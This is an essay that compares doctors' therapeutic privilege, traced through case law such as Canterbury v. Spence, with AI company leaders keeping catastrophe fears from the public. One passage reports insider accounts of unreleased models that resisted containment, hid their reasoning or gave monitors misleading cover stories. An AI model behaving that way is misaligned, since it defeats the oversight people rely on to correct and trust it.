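# Therapeutic privilege in medicine and the case for keeping AI catastrophe fears from the public

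## What therapeutic privilege is and why it is compared with silence about AI risk

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed permission to withhold relevant information from a competent patient because disclosure itself would harm that patient. English courts call it the therapeutic exception. It is an exception to informed consent, the rule that a patient's agreement to treatment counts only if the doctor told the patient what matters to the choice. American courts first recognized the privilege in the mid-twentieth century. Doctors rarely plead it and judges accept it even less often, according to Carr's doctoral thesis, *The 'therapeutic privilege exception'* (2023). Doctors were withholding such information long before the law recognized the privilege, and as late as the 1960s many regarded doing so as ordinary kindness.

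People who build artificial intelligence, such as the leaders of AI companies, may believe that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control (catastrophic AI risk), and may keep quiet about it to avoid frightening people. A doctor who hides a grave diagnosis gives much the same reason, and people in medicine have long argued about it.

### What the privilege covers

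In a hypothetical case of therapeutic privilege, Anna needs surgery on a narrowed artery in her neck. About two in a hundred patients have a stroke during the operation. Anna had a heart attack last month and fear gives her chest pain, so her surgeon thinks that telling her about the stroke risk could cause another heart attack. He explains what he will do but doesn't mention the risk of stroke, and she signs the consent form.

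The chance of a stroke is a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know about before deciding. Somerville's *Therapeutic Privilege* (1984) recounts that Canadian courts used to ask what a reasonable physician would disclose, until the Supreme Court of Canada, relying on the American case Canterbury v. Spence (1972), began to ask what a reasonable patient would want to know. A surgeon who withheld the same information as his colleagues had little to justify under the older test, but Anna's surgeon owes her the information under the newer one and needs a reason to withhold it. He also still needs her agreement to the operation. LSU Law's *The Therapeutic Exception*, an American legal guide, begins with the point that the privilege is an exception to informed consent, not to consent itself.

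Small changes to Anna's case take it outside the privilege. If she arrives unconscious and will die without surgery, the surgeon operates without telling her anything because he can't. If she has advanced dementia, he talks to whoever makes decisions for her. The American Medical Association's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) separates both situations from the privilege, which concerns patients who could hear the truth and decide.

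Or Anna may waive disclosure by saying that she wants the operation but would rather not hear the risks. *Don't Lie but Don't Tell the Whole Truth* (Edwin, 2008) distinguishes a waiver, where the patient decides that the information would hurt, from the privilege, where the doctor decides this for her. A family cannot waive disclosure for a competent patient just by asking. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2008) describes an 83-year-old woman of Russian descent with metastatic cancer, whose two sons insist that the doctor not tell her because, they say, she is terrified of cancer and might even kill herself. A doctor who agreed would have to rely on the privilege, which the college says may apply in principle if telling her would cause clear and serious harm.

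If Anna asks whether the operation can cause a stroke and the surgeon says no, he has gone beyond withholding information and lied. Doctors once made little of this distinction. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* opens with a physician named Collins, who concluded in 1927 that "every physician should cultivate lying as a fine art". Most people now find a doctor's silence easier to forgive than a doctor's lie, though bioethicists have seldom examined why. The difference is smaller than it seems, because silence can leave Anna with the same false belief as a lie would, that nothing much can go wrong in surgery.

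Therapeutic privilege is hardest to distinguish from incapacity. A competent patient can understand and weigh the information needed for a decision. LSU Law raises the possibility that a patient so fragile that the consent conversation would injure her may not be competent, in which case the doctor should consider asking a court about a guardian. If that were always so, the privilege would apply to nobody. Carr replies, in effect, that some patients, including some people with intellectual disabilities, have capacity until they are told about too many risks. Anna, who has a fragile heart but sound judgment, is a simpler counterexample.

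### Concealment before informed consent

Like most histories of medical concealment, Carr's starts with Hippocrates. The passage comes from *Decorum*, a text in the Hippocratic collection, where the physician is told to conceal most things from the patient and to reveal nothing of the patient's present or future condition. In *Hippocrates and informed consent*, Miles (2009) thinks this is the wrong text to rely on. Scholars have dated *Decorum* to the early Christian era, centuries after Hippocrates, and the surviving text is badly corrupted. Works from around Hippocrates' lifetime favor telling the patient. Miles quotes *Diseases I*, which lists failing to tell a dying patient that he will die as an error. Some of these early writers advise waiting before giving a prognosis, but Miles reads this as caution about being wrong, much as a modern doctor waits for the biopsy, rather than a wish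 to spare anyone's feelings.

Later sources are less ambiguous. Henri de Mondeville, a surgeon who died around 1325, advised colleagues to promise every patient a cure but to tell the parents or friends if there was danger. Thomas Percival wrote in his *Medical Ethics* of 1803 that it was a gross wrong to tell the truth to a patient whose questions, "if faithfully answered, might prove fatal". According to Carr, the American Medical Association's first code of ethics adopted Percival's views almost unaltered.

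The AMA's 1847 *Code of Ethics* gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient, on the grounds that a doctor's words or manner, as well as his acts, could shorten a sick person's life. Doctors were to warn the patient's friends of real danger, but the patient only "if absolutely necessary", and even then to leave the task to another tactful person if they could. The same paragraph also objected that gloomy forecasts "savor of empiricism", the period's word for quackery, because they magnify the importance of the doctor's own services.

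Nobody seems to have had much evidence that telling patients the truth could kill them. The *Valedictory Address* to Harvard's medical graduates of 1858 describes a man who came for an opinion on his lungs, asked directly whether he had tubercles, and was told that he did. He died within six weeks, and the speaker never doubted that hearing the truth had hastened his death. But the examination had already shown cavities and disease "in full blast", and the speaker described death as waiting at the door, so the man would probably have died about as soon if he hadn't been told.

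Doctors' habit of withholding bad news began to turn into a doctrine in 1946, when the American academic Hubert Smith published an article on the "therapeutic privilege". In Carr's summary, Smith held that doctors should normally disclose information and should answer direct questions truthfully. They could make an exception when telling the patient risked death or serious harm to health, and when protecting the patient outweighed any good that telling might do. Smith had in mind "violent psychological reactions" that would worsen the illness or leave the patient unable to consent. Carr suspects that fear of lawsuits helped produce the idea, since a patient injured by bad news might sue the doctor who delivered it.

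Charles Lund, writing in the same year, gave doctors more latitude than Smith, whose version is a narrow exception for medical danger. Lund thought a patient could benefit from not hearing a diagnosis such as cancer if hearing it might delay treatment. Beyond a wish to avoid shock, he did not specify how much harm a doctor had to foresee. His version comes close to plain paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for that person's good. Both versions reached the courts.

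### How doctors changed their minds about cancer

Researchers measured the practice in cancer care. The best-known survey, published by Oken in 1961, covered 219 doctors in Chicago. About 90% said they preferred not to tell a patient of a cancer diagnosis. In *Communication*, Tomori, Angelos and Bennett place the survey at the city's Michael Reese Hospital and add that even the doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy". The doctors mostly attributed their policy to experience, but their answers to Oken's other questions suggested that feelings and prior convictions had more influence.

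Earlier surveys had found results similar to Chicago's. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that 31% of some 440 Philadelphia doctors said in 1953 that they always told patients the details of the diagnosis, as did 16% of 5,000 doctors surveyed in 1960. Doctors of the period commonly feared that the news would cause sudden shock and loss of hope. One Philadelphia respondent described a patient who had seemed well until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and declined steadily until he died. This account resembles the Harvard story from a century earlier and is no better as evidence, since untreated or untreatable cancer causes the same decline in patients who don't know they have it.

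Most patients said they wanted to know. In 1950, Kelly and Friesen asked 100 people with cancer and 100 without, and 89% of the first group and 82% of the second said they would prefer to be told. The general public was more divided. When interviewers for the American Cancer Society asked adults in 1948, 1955 and 1962 whether "the person" should be told if a doctor found cancer, between 60% and 64% gave a clear yes each time. The wording may explain part of the gap, since Kelly and Friesen asked people about themselves and the society's interviewers asked about somebody else. People may well want to protect others more than they want to be protected themselves.

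Doctors' stated preferences later reversed. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979) sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 members of a university hospital's medical staff, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell. The comparison with Oken's results is limited because the two surveys covered staff at different hospitals and the questionnaire recorded what doctors said they preferred, not what they did with patients. Also, only 38% of those asked replied, perhaps the more open ones. But the shift was real even if 97% overstates it. If every doctor who didn't reply had favoured concealment, more than a third of the staff would still have preferred telling, against about one in ten of Oken's respondents.

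The basis for the policy did not change. In both surveys doctors named clinical experience as the main influence on it, so one generation had apparently concluded from the same kind of experience that it should conceal bad news, and the next that it should tell. Novack and colleagues wrote that doctors were still acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than properly designed studies. The reversal is therefore good evidence of what the profession came to think proper, but poor evidence on whether bad news injures people, because neither generation had measured that.

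The reversal was not complete everywhere. Carr cites a 1997 British survey in which only 37% of respondents said they always told patients about a cancer diagnosis. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* reports that 37 of 164 doctors said their usual policy was not to inform patients, and nearly half thought that whether this was ethical depended on the situation. Professional rules changed more than practice did. The American Medical Association's first code had made concealment a sacred duty, but since 2006 the association has called it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent.

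### The comparison with AI leaders

In the comparison, an AI company leader corresponds to the doctor and the public to the patient. The grave diagnosis corresponds to a belief that the technology may end in catastrophe, and the harm to avoid is fear and its consequences, such as despair or panic. In both cases, one side has knowledge that the other mostly lacks, believes that sharing it would do harm, and makes that judgment without asking the people concerned.

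Medicine once had a public version of the same dispute. In the 1950s, cancer specialists wrote pamphlets on warning signs so that people would see a doctor sooner. Tomori and colleagues report that some physicians complained that the campaign was spreading "mass cancerophobia" and that the money should go to basic research. Others answered that fear, delay and ignorance made cancer more dangerous. This dispute is closer to the AI case than Anna's case is, because it concerned a whole population that no doctor had examined, most of whom did not have the disease.

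Protective silence is withholding a belief to spare the hearer distress. Leaders are not practising it if they say little about extinction because investors are listening, because a lawyer advised it, because talk of doom might bring on regulation, or because they doubt the estimate. The older medical texts contain the same mixture of motives. The early Greek physician who waited until the disease was clear was guarding against error, and the American doctor of 1847 who avoided gloomy forecasts so as not to look like a quack was guarding his reputation. Only the doctor who feared that the words would hurt the patient was being protective. People usually have several motives at once, and an observer cannot identify them from the silence alone. A leader who tells the public that the danger is negligible while privately believing otherwise is no longer keeping silent. The same would have been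 true of Anna's surgeon if he had answered no.

A doctor who claims the privilege has to satisfy several conditions, and each has a counterpart for the AI leader:

- The harm has to be grave enough, and it has to come from the telling. Somerville held that suffering is always a form of harm but not necessarily the kind that the privilege requires. For AI the question is what the public would suffer on hearing the belief, and whether fear alone is enough.
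- Someone has to show that the harm is likely, for this patient and not for patients in general. A leader would be making the prediction about millions of strangers.
- The reason has to be the patient's protection. Getting the patient to accept treatment, or sparing the doctor trouble, is a different reason, and a company has many interests of its own in how the public feels.
- The doctor acts as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another's interest, and the patient is deciding about her own body. Whether an AI leader owes the public anything similar, and what decision the public would be making, are open questions.
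- Silence brings duties with it. Where a doctor delays, the AMA expects careful monitoring and a definite plan for offering the full truth later. Staged disclosure, which means telling the whole truth over a planned period at a pace set with the hearer, would require a leader to say when the rest is coming and to let the public have a say in the pace.

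## What AI company leaders have said about catastrophe, and their reasons for reticence

A leader could claim something like therapeutic privilege only if he believed that AI might end in catastrophe and kept that belief from the public to spare people fear. Many people at the leading AI companies do hold that belief, but by the autumn of 2026 a good number of them were saying so openly. Those who have argued for saying less have mostly had reasons other than sparing the public fear.

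### What leaders and staff said in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he also warned that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could be able to seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months.

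A day later he said "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. *IA, Amodei accusa l'industria* (Mannelli, 2026) gives a longer version, in which Amodei said that the dangers were real and that much of the industry had lied about them, but that Anthropic never had. He listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and damage to the economy. He opposed a total ban, partly because it would mean giving up medical cures and partly because other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway.

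This accusation is of limited use for the medical comparison because Amodei was describing lies, and a surgeon who lies to Anna about the risk of stroke has already gone beyond the privilege. In the passage that Mannelli quotes, Amodei was also talking about his competitors, and he named no company and gave no motive. In a November 2025 interview for the CBS program *60 Minutes*, he likened AI companies that keep quiet about known dangers to tobacco and opioid firms. That comparison suggests he had a commercial motive in mind rather than a wish to spare the public worry.

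The same weekend, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed the call to slow down. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports a post in which he described two ways that AI progress "could go very badly": humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. In October he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He did not extend this to the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

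Asking the world to accept some harm is fairly close to asking for its consent, and people can't sensibly accept a risk without some idea of its size. Neither Scribner nor Stanciuc reports Altman giving a probability. Anna's surgeon would be in the same position if he told her that a stroke was possible but not that the chance was two in a hundred. A leader can be open about a danger without saying how likely he thinks it is, though whether Altman owes anyone a number is a separate question.

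Members of staff have been blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on September 7 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, quote him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Some of them think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles reports that a second former Anthropic safety researcher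 raised similar concerns that week.

Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. He put the companies' decision to carry on down to commercial pressure and the fear of losing the race to less responsible competitors.

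Hubinger's figure was not a secret. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

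Amodei's "something goes seriously wrong" is still milder than Hubinger's "kill all humans". Similarly, some Chicago doctors in Oken's day told patients their diagnosis but avoided the word "cancer". But one phrase is weak evidence, and Amodei did not use soothing words about AI agents taking over the internet.

Better evidence that the companies know more than they tell the public came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or produced a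 misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

The staff in Mills's report complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and might put profit ahead of safety. Nothing in the report suggests that executives were keeping quiet to avoid frightening people. The staff's complaint is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority, though Marks may have meant senior researchers, and Mills's sources came from more than one company. The medical comparison doesn't apply to any executive who really is out of touch, because a doctor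 who thinks a tumor is benign isn't withholding a diagnosis of cancer.

### Has anyone admitted to protective silence?

No AI company leader seems to have said publicly that he kept a belief in catastrophe to himself to avoid frightening people, and no employee or adviser seems to have reported a leader giving that reason in private. Someone may have said it in an interview or memo that went unnoticed, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that no leader thinks this way.

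We should also expect few admissions, because a leader who announced that he was hiding something dreadful for the public's own good would frighten the public by saying so. The doctors Oken surveyed could admit to concealing cancer because their patients weren't going to read their answers. Nobody appears to have given AI executives a similar questionnaire. The AI Impacts figures show how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was, but not what they told other people.

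The nearest thing to an insider's account of reticence comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, defines "pessimism aversion" as a tendency, found particularly among elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative", and calls it a variant of optimism bias. Some of this behavior would look much like protective silence from outside, since an executive with this aversion also plays down bad news. But he does it because he doesn't want to hear the news himself, which makes him more like a patient who changes the subject than a doctor who decides that the patient can't bear to know.

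Suleyman described meeting this attitude in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He had always felt like "the weirdo in the corner who's raising the alarm", and people in Silicon Valley sometimes called him a "decel", short for decelerationist. He then gave advice that does amount to saying less about catastrophe. He had found that national security officials responded to talk of criminals and hostile groups misusing AI, whereas talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off because they saw it as pure speculation. He was especially tired of hearing about paperclips, a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them.

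This is first-hand testimony from a leader who favored dropping a frightening subject, but he said he worried that officials would stop listening and gave no sign of thinking that it would upset them. He also thought that AI pursuing its own goals would not be an issue for several years, though it might become a serious concern in eight, ten or twelve. His ten-part program for containing the technology included a mass public movement that understands AI and demands controls on it, which suggests that he was not trying to keep the public calm.

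A clearer example of the protective motive comes from two people who weren't company leaders. In early 2020, as warnings of a pandemic mounted, two friends in an Uber were discussing the virus and how they were preparing for it. One wanted to talk more discreetly so as not to scare the driver. Both believed that a deadly disease was spreading and would soon affect everyone, including the driver.

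It is hard to see how the discretion would have helped the driver. He had at least as much reason as his passengers to want the information, and perhaps more, since he spent his working day in a closed car with strangers. If the friend expected him to panic, the friend was assuming he couldn't cope with something both passengers were coping with, when all they knew about him was his job. Someone who thought the virus was harmless would have had a reason to object to alarming talk, but the argument should then have been about whether the virus was dangerous.

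People react in a similar way to warnings about AI. When Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, some people were mainly concerned that the press had not explained how he reached the number, so readers might worry too much. A reader who worries as if the chance were 20%, but would settle on 7% after looking into the method, is worrying too much. But that seems a minor problem compared with the possibility that Hinton is roughly right. The same goes for the usual fears about panic. Frightened people may hoard toilet paper, start a run on a sound bank or march in favor of badly designed laws. Those reactions are worse than a calm and well-judged response, but if nobody warns people, they will probably do nothing, because they won't know there is anything to respond to.

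The Uber driver could have opened a window, bought supplies or taken a week off, whereas a person who learns that AI might kill everyone can do little about it at home. This difference is a point in favor of silence about AI. The person's options are mostly political, such as voting, writing to a representative or joining a campaign. The information is therefore less useful to each person alone, but it still has use because the decisions at issue are largely public ones.

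### Fear that the message will fail, and fear for the company's image

Suleyman's reason for avoiding superintelligence has some experimental support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem with talk of extinction is that it doesn't get people to act. They wanted to find out which messages about AI would be most likely to make people do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

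Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last with most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. Reminders of death make people anxious, and they dismiss the message to protect themselves. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them. Finally, an AI takeover resembles nothing in their lives.

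People in the test chose among messages, so the scores show only how the themes compare with each other. The test had no group that saw no message, so a message about extinction could come last of the six and still persuade more people than saying nothing would. Trippenbach and colleagues also collected the answers in October 2025, before AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, and the danger may seem less abstract now. They did not measure distress.

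Their first explanation does involve distress, which makes this motive look a little like a doctor's. But they mind the anxiety because it stops people listening, and they want people to listen so that they can hope to build public demand for regulation. Their remedy is to talk about jobs and children instead. The doctor Lund described in 1946, who might keep quiet about cancer if the word would make the patient put off treatment, reasoned similarly. Silence meant to steer the patient's decision differs from silence meant to prevent an injury, and the law does not accept a wish to secure the patient's agreement as grounds for the privilege.

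Companies also have an image to protect. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Amodei damages his industry by talking about safety so much, because the word makes people think of danger. Airlines had learned this by the 1930s, when, according to the historian Richard Popp, whom Gioino cites, they had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, which might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke with the custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

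An airline that keeps mountains out of its advertisements spares nervous passengers some anxiety, but its aim is to sell tickets. Airlines still had to give a safety briefing on board, so passengers heard what to do in an emergency regardless of the advertising. In her article, Gioino advises a company that she thinks talks too much. She gives no example of an AI leader who took the advice.

In a post that Gioino summarizes, Amodei wrote that people distrust AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because chief executives talk about risk. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. None of the polls she cites shows whether executives' warnings caused this distrust, so both explanations remain guesses.

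Leaders also have a financial reason to be careful about what they say, since a chief executive about to take a company public might well avoid the subject of extinction. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Amodei still called for a slowdown about a month before Anthropic's expected listing, and Mills reports that he repeated the call when the company went public.

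### The charge that leaders exaggerate

Many critics think AI leaders talk about catastrophe too much, and for selfish reasons. After Amodei's *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) told readers not to buy his "doomerism" and added that the regulation he wanted was, conveniently, the kind Anthropic could afford. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused him of overhyping the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei answered that outsiders could already verify some of his claims and that whether others proved right would depend on the future, but said "we're calling it as best we can".

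Amodei was less patient with a related accusation a few months earlier. People such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had reportedly suggested that Amodei thought only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the whole industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said that being called a doomer made him very angry.

If the critics are right that a leader exaggerates the danger, he has no frightening belief to withhold, so the comparison with therapeutic privilege doesn't apply to him. His medical counterpart would be the doctor in the AMA's 1847 code whose gloomy forecasts made his own services seem more important.

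It isn't clear that it fits Amodei. Regulation might well help Anthropic against smaller rivals, but a chief executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for it too, so we can't infer much about his beliefs from the request. The staff's statements are better evidence of sincerity. Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" seems to be a reply to people who thought the warnings were marketing. A researcher who resigns and calls his employer irresponsible does little to promote it. The fears could still be wrong. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take a job at a company known for worrying about it, so their agreement is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right.

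The suspicion of hype also makes warnings less frightening, because a person who hears "this could kill us all" as a sales pitch will not worry much about it. That weakens the case for protective silence, at least for as long as the suspicion lasts. The suspicion also gives leaders a reason to say less that has nothing to do with the public's feelings, since most people dislike being called a doomer or a decel.

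A company could both exaggerate and withhold. It might talk freely about superintelligence, which makes its products sound powerful, but say very little about how its latest unreleased model behaved in testing if disclosing the results would make the company sound reckless. Fear of embarrassment, lawsuits or regulators would explain that silence at least as well as concern about distressing the public.

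## What a doctor must show before staying silent

Judges have set the conditions for therapeutic privilege mostly in lawsuits over risks the patient wasn't told about. A doctor needs the privilege only if the risk was material. Courts differ on how serious and how likely the harm from telling the patient must be, and they have sometimes disagreed on who must prove it. An AI leader who kept quiet to avoid frightening the public would struggle to meet these conditions, chiefly because he hasn't examined the people he is trying to protect.

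### Canterbury v. Spence

Jerry Canterbury was 19 when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. In February 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him that he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back of a vertebra, to correct a suspected ruptured disc. Spence didn't mention that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked by phone whether the operation was serious, Spence said "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury slipped off his hospital bed while nobody was with him, and a few hours later he couldn't move his legs. At the trial nine years later he still walked on crutches and had lasting damage to his bladder and bowels.

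The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial. It measured the doctor's duty by what a reasonable patient would want to know instead of by medical custom, the standard most American courts then used. Under the court's test, whether a risk is material depends on how often the injury happens and how bad it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material.

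The court set no percentage, and none can be drawn from the earlier cases it listed. Doctors had a duty to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss in one case and a 3% chance of death, paralysis or other injury in another. Other doctors were not held liable for failing to mention a 1.5% chance of losing an eye, or a 1-in-800,000 chance of aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow. It is hard to imagine a patient who would care about the hearing loss but not the eye, so the judges were probably applying different tests.

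The D.C. Circuit accepted that a doctor could sometimes withhold even a material risk if hearing about it would make the patient so ill or distraught that they couldn't decide rationally, became harder to treat, or suffered psychological damage. But it wanted tight limits on the privilege, which otherwise "might devour the disclosure rule itself". Almost every risk worth mentioning is frightening, the worst ones most of all, so if ordinary fright were enough, doctors would only have to mention the risks that matter least. The court therefore required the reaction that the doctor foresees to be "menacing".

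Spence testified that telling patients about the 1% risk of paralysis might put them off an operation they needed, or upset them enough to spoil the result. The court rejected the first reason. The second could have counted if he had been talking about Canterbury, but he was talking about patients in general, whom he said he would not warn of paralysis "because of the small percentage, one per cent, that exists". The court found no evidence that Canterbury's emotional makeup justified concealment. Even if there had been such evidence, it saw no reason why Spence couldn't have told Canterbury's mother.

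According to an obituary in the Valley News, Spence eventually won, and Canterbury went from crutches to a wheelchair and finally to bed. A doctor can win such a case even if the privilege didn't apply, because the D.C. Circuit's rules require the patient to prove both that the doctor should have disclosed the risk and that a prudent person, properly informed, would have refused the operation.

### How much harm is enough

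Later in 1972, the Supreme Court of California defined the harm more narrowly in *Cobbs v. Grant*. Ralph Cobbs's surgeon had explained the operation for his duodenal ulcer but none of its risks, which included a roughly 5% chance of injury to the spleen. Cobbs bled internally and lost his spleen, then developed a second ulcer, lost half his stomach, and bled again. The court ordered a new trial and said that a doctor who withheld such risks would have to prove that disclosure threatened to upset the patient so seriously that he could not "dispassionately weigh the risks" of refusing treatment.

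That standard is demanding. In a Missouri case that the Californian judges cited, a patient facing shock therapy was depressed, agitated and crying, had marital problems and had been drinking. The Missouri court held that his doctors should still have told him the risks, because he was legally competent and there was no emergency.

The California standard also protects a patient's ability to weigh the risks of treatment. Anna can weigh a 2% risk of stroke, but her surgeon fears that doing so will give her a heart attack. Read literally, *Cobbs* would not excuse his silence. *Canterbury* is worded more broadly, covering any threat to the patient's well-being that a sound medical judgment would recognize, and some later American courts have said expressly that physical harm counts.

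Anna's case resembles that of Paul Nishi, a Honolulu dentist with high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and chest pain so severe that he needed narcotic injections. His doctors suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the body's main artery, and wanted to inject a dye that would make it visible on an X-ray. They knew the dye could cause paralysis but didn't tell him. The dye paralyzed his legs, and he turned out to have no aneurysm. One of the doctors, Alfred Hartwell, testified that Nishi was already very frightened, and that if you frighten a man with serious heart disease further, "you have a problem which you have created".

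In *Nishi v. Hartwell* (1970), the Supreme Court of Hawaii thought this so clearly sufficient that it upheld the dismissal without a jury verdict. The doctors were describing one man whom they had examined, and fear could believably have led to physical injury, so this is about as strong as a claim of privilege gets. But Hartwell weakened it by testifying that Nishi needed no warning because, as a dentist, he had given thousands of injections and knew that every one carries some hazard. Either Nishi already understood the danger, and there was little to protect him from, or he knew only that injections can go wrong and didn't know about the risk of paralysis, which he would have wanted to hear about.

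Canada's leading case, *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), also resembles Anna's. Reibl had an operation solely to lower his risk of a future stroke, and had a stroke during it or immediately afterwards. In a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, Chief Justice Laskin explained why a reasonable person might have refused the operation: Reibl was about eighteen months from earning a pension, there was no emergency, and the stroke he was trying to prevent lay at some unknown point in the future. A surgeon looking only at Reibl's arteries might have missed that the risk mattered to him partly because of his job.

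Laskin added that some patients might be "unable to cope with facts relevant to recommended surgery or treatment", and that a doctor might then be justified in withholding those facts or putting them in general terms. Nothing suggested that Reibl was such a patient, or even "emotionally taut", so the remark didn't affect the result. It also left unclear how severe a patient's reaction had to be, since "unable to cope" could cover anything from crying for an evening to suicide.

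Twelve years later the same court, the Supreme Court of Canada, set a clearer threshold in *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), a dispute about access to medical records. A doctor must normally let a patient see her file unless there is a "significant likelihood of a substantial adverse effect" on her physical, mental or emotional health. The harm must be both likely and substantial, so neither a remote chance that the patient will attempt suicide nor a near certainty that she will be upset for a while is enough. The court also observed that refusing can itself do harm, because the patient may imagine something worse than what is in the file.

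Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, argues that courts should apply the *McInerney* threshold to consent to treatment, which that case was not about, because the same reasons hold. He argues that courts should also require the harm to last, and points out that Canadian negligence law compensates people for psychological injury only when it is serious and prolonged. It would be odd to let a doctor conceal a risk of paralysis to spare a patient a few days of distress too minor to sue over. The English exception, as the UK Supreme Court stated it in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), similarly requires serious detriment to the patient's health.

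### Evidence about this patient

In 2017, Singapore's Court of Appeal explicitly required evidence about the individual patient. Mr Hii had a lung tumor, and a scan showed two nodules in his pancreas that might also be cancer. A second scan found nothing there. His surgeon recommended removing the nodules in a major operation that takes out the head of the pancreas and parts of nearby organs. Hii agreed. The nodules turned out to be harmless, but one of the surgical joins broke down, and he lost his spleen and more of his pancreas. He sued over the advice and lost because his doctors had told him the diagnosis was uncertain and explained the alternatives, including waiting six months for another scan.

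In *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, Austin (2019) explains the order of questions the court set out for later cases. The patient first identifies what the doctor left out and why it was material. The court then asks whether the doctor had that information and, finally, whether he had a good reason to withhold it. If the reason is therapeutic privilege, the court asks whether this patient had a condition that meant he "in fact was likely to be harmed" by the information, or whether his ability to decide was seriously impaired. Other doctors' willingness to withhold the information is not decisive.

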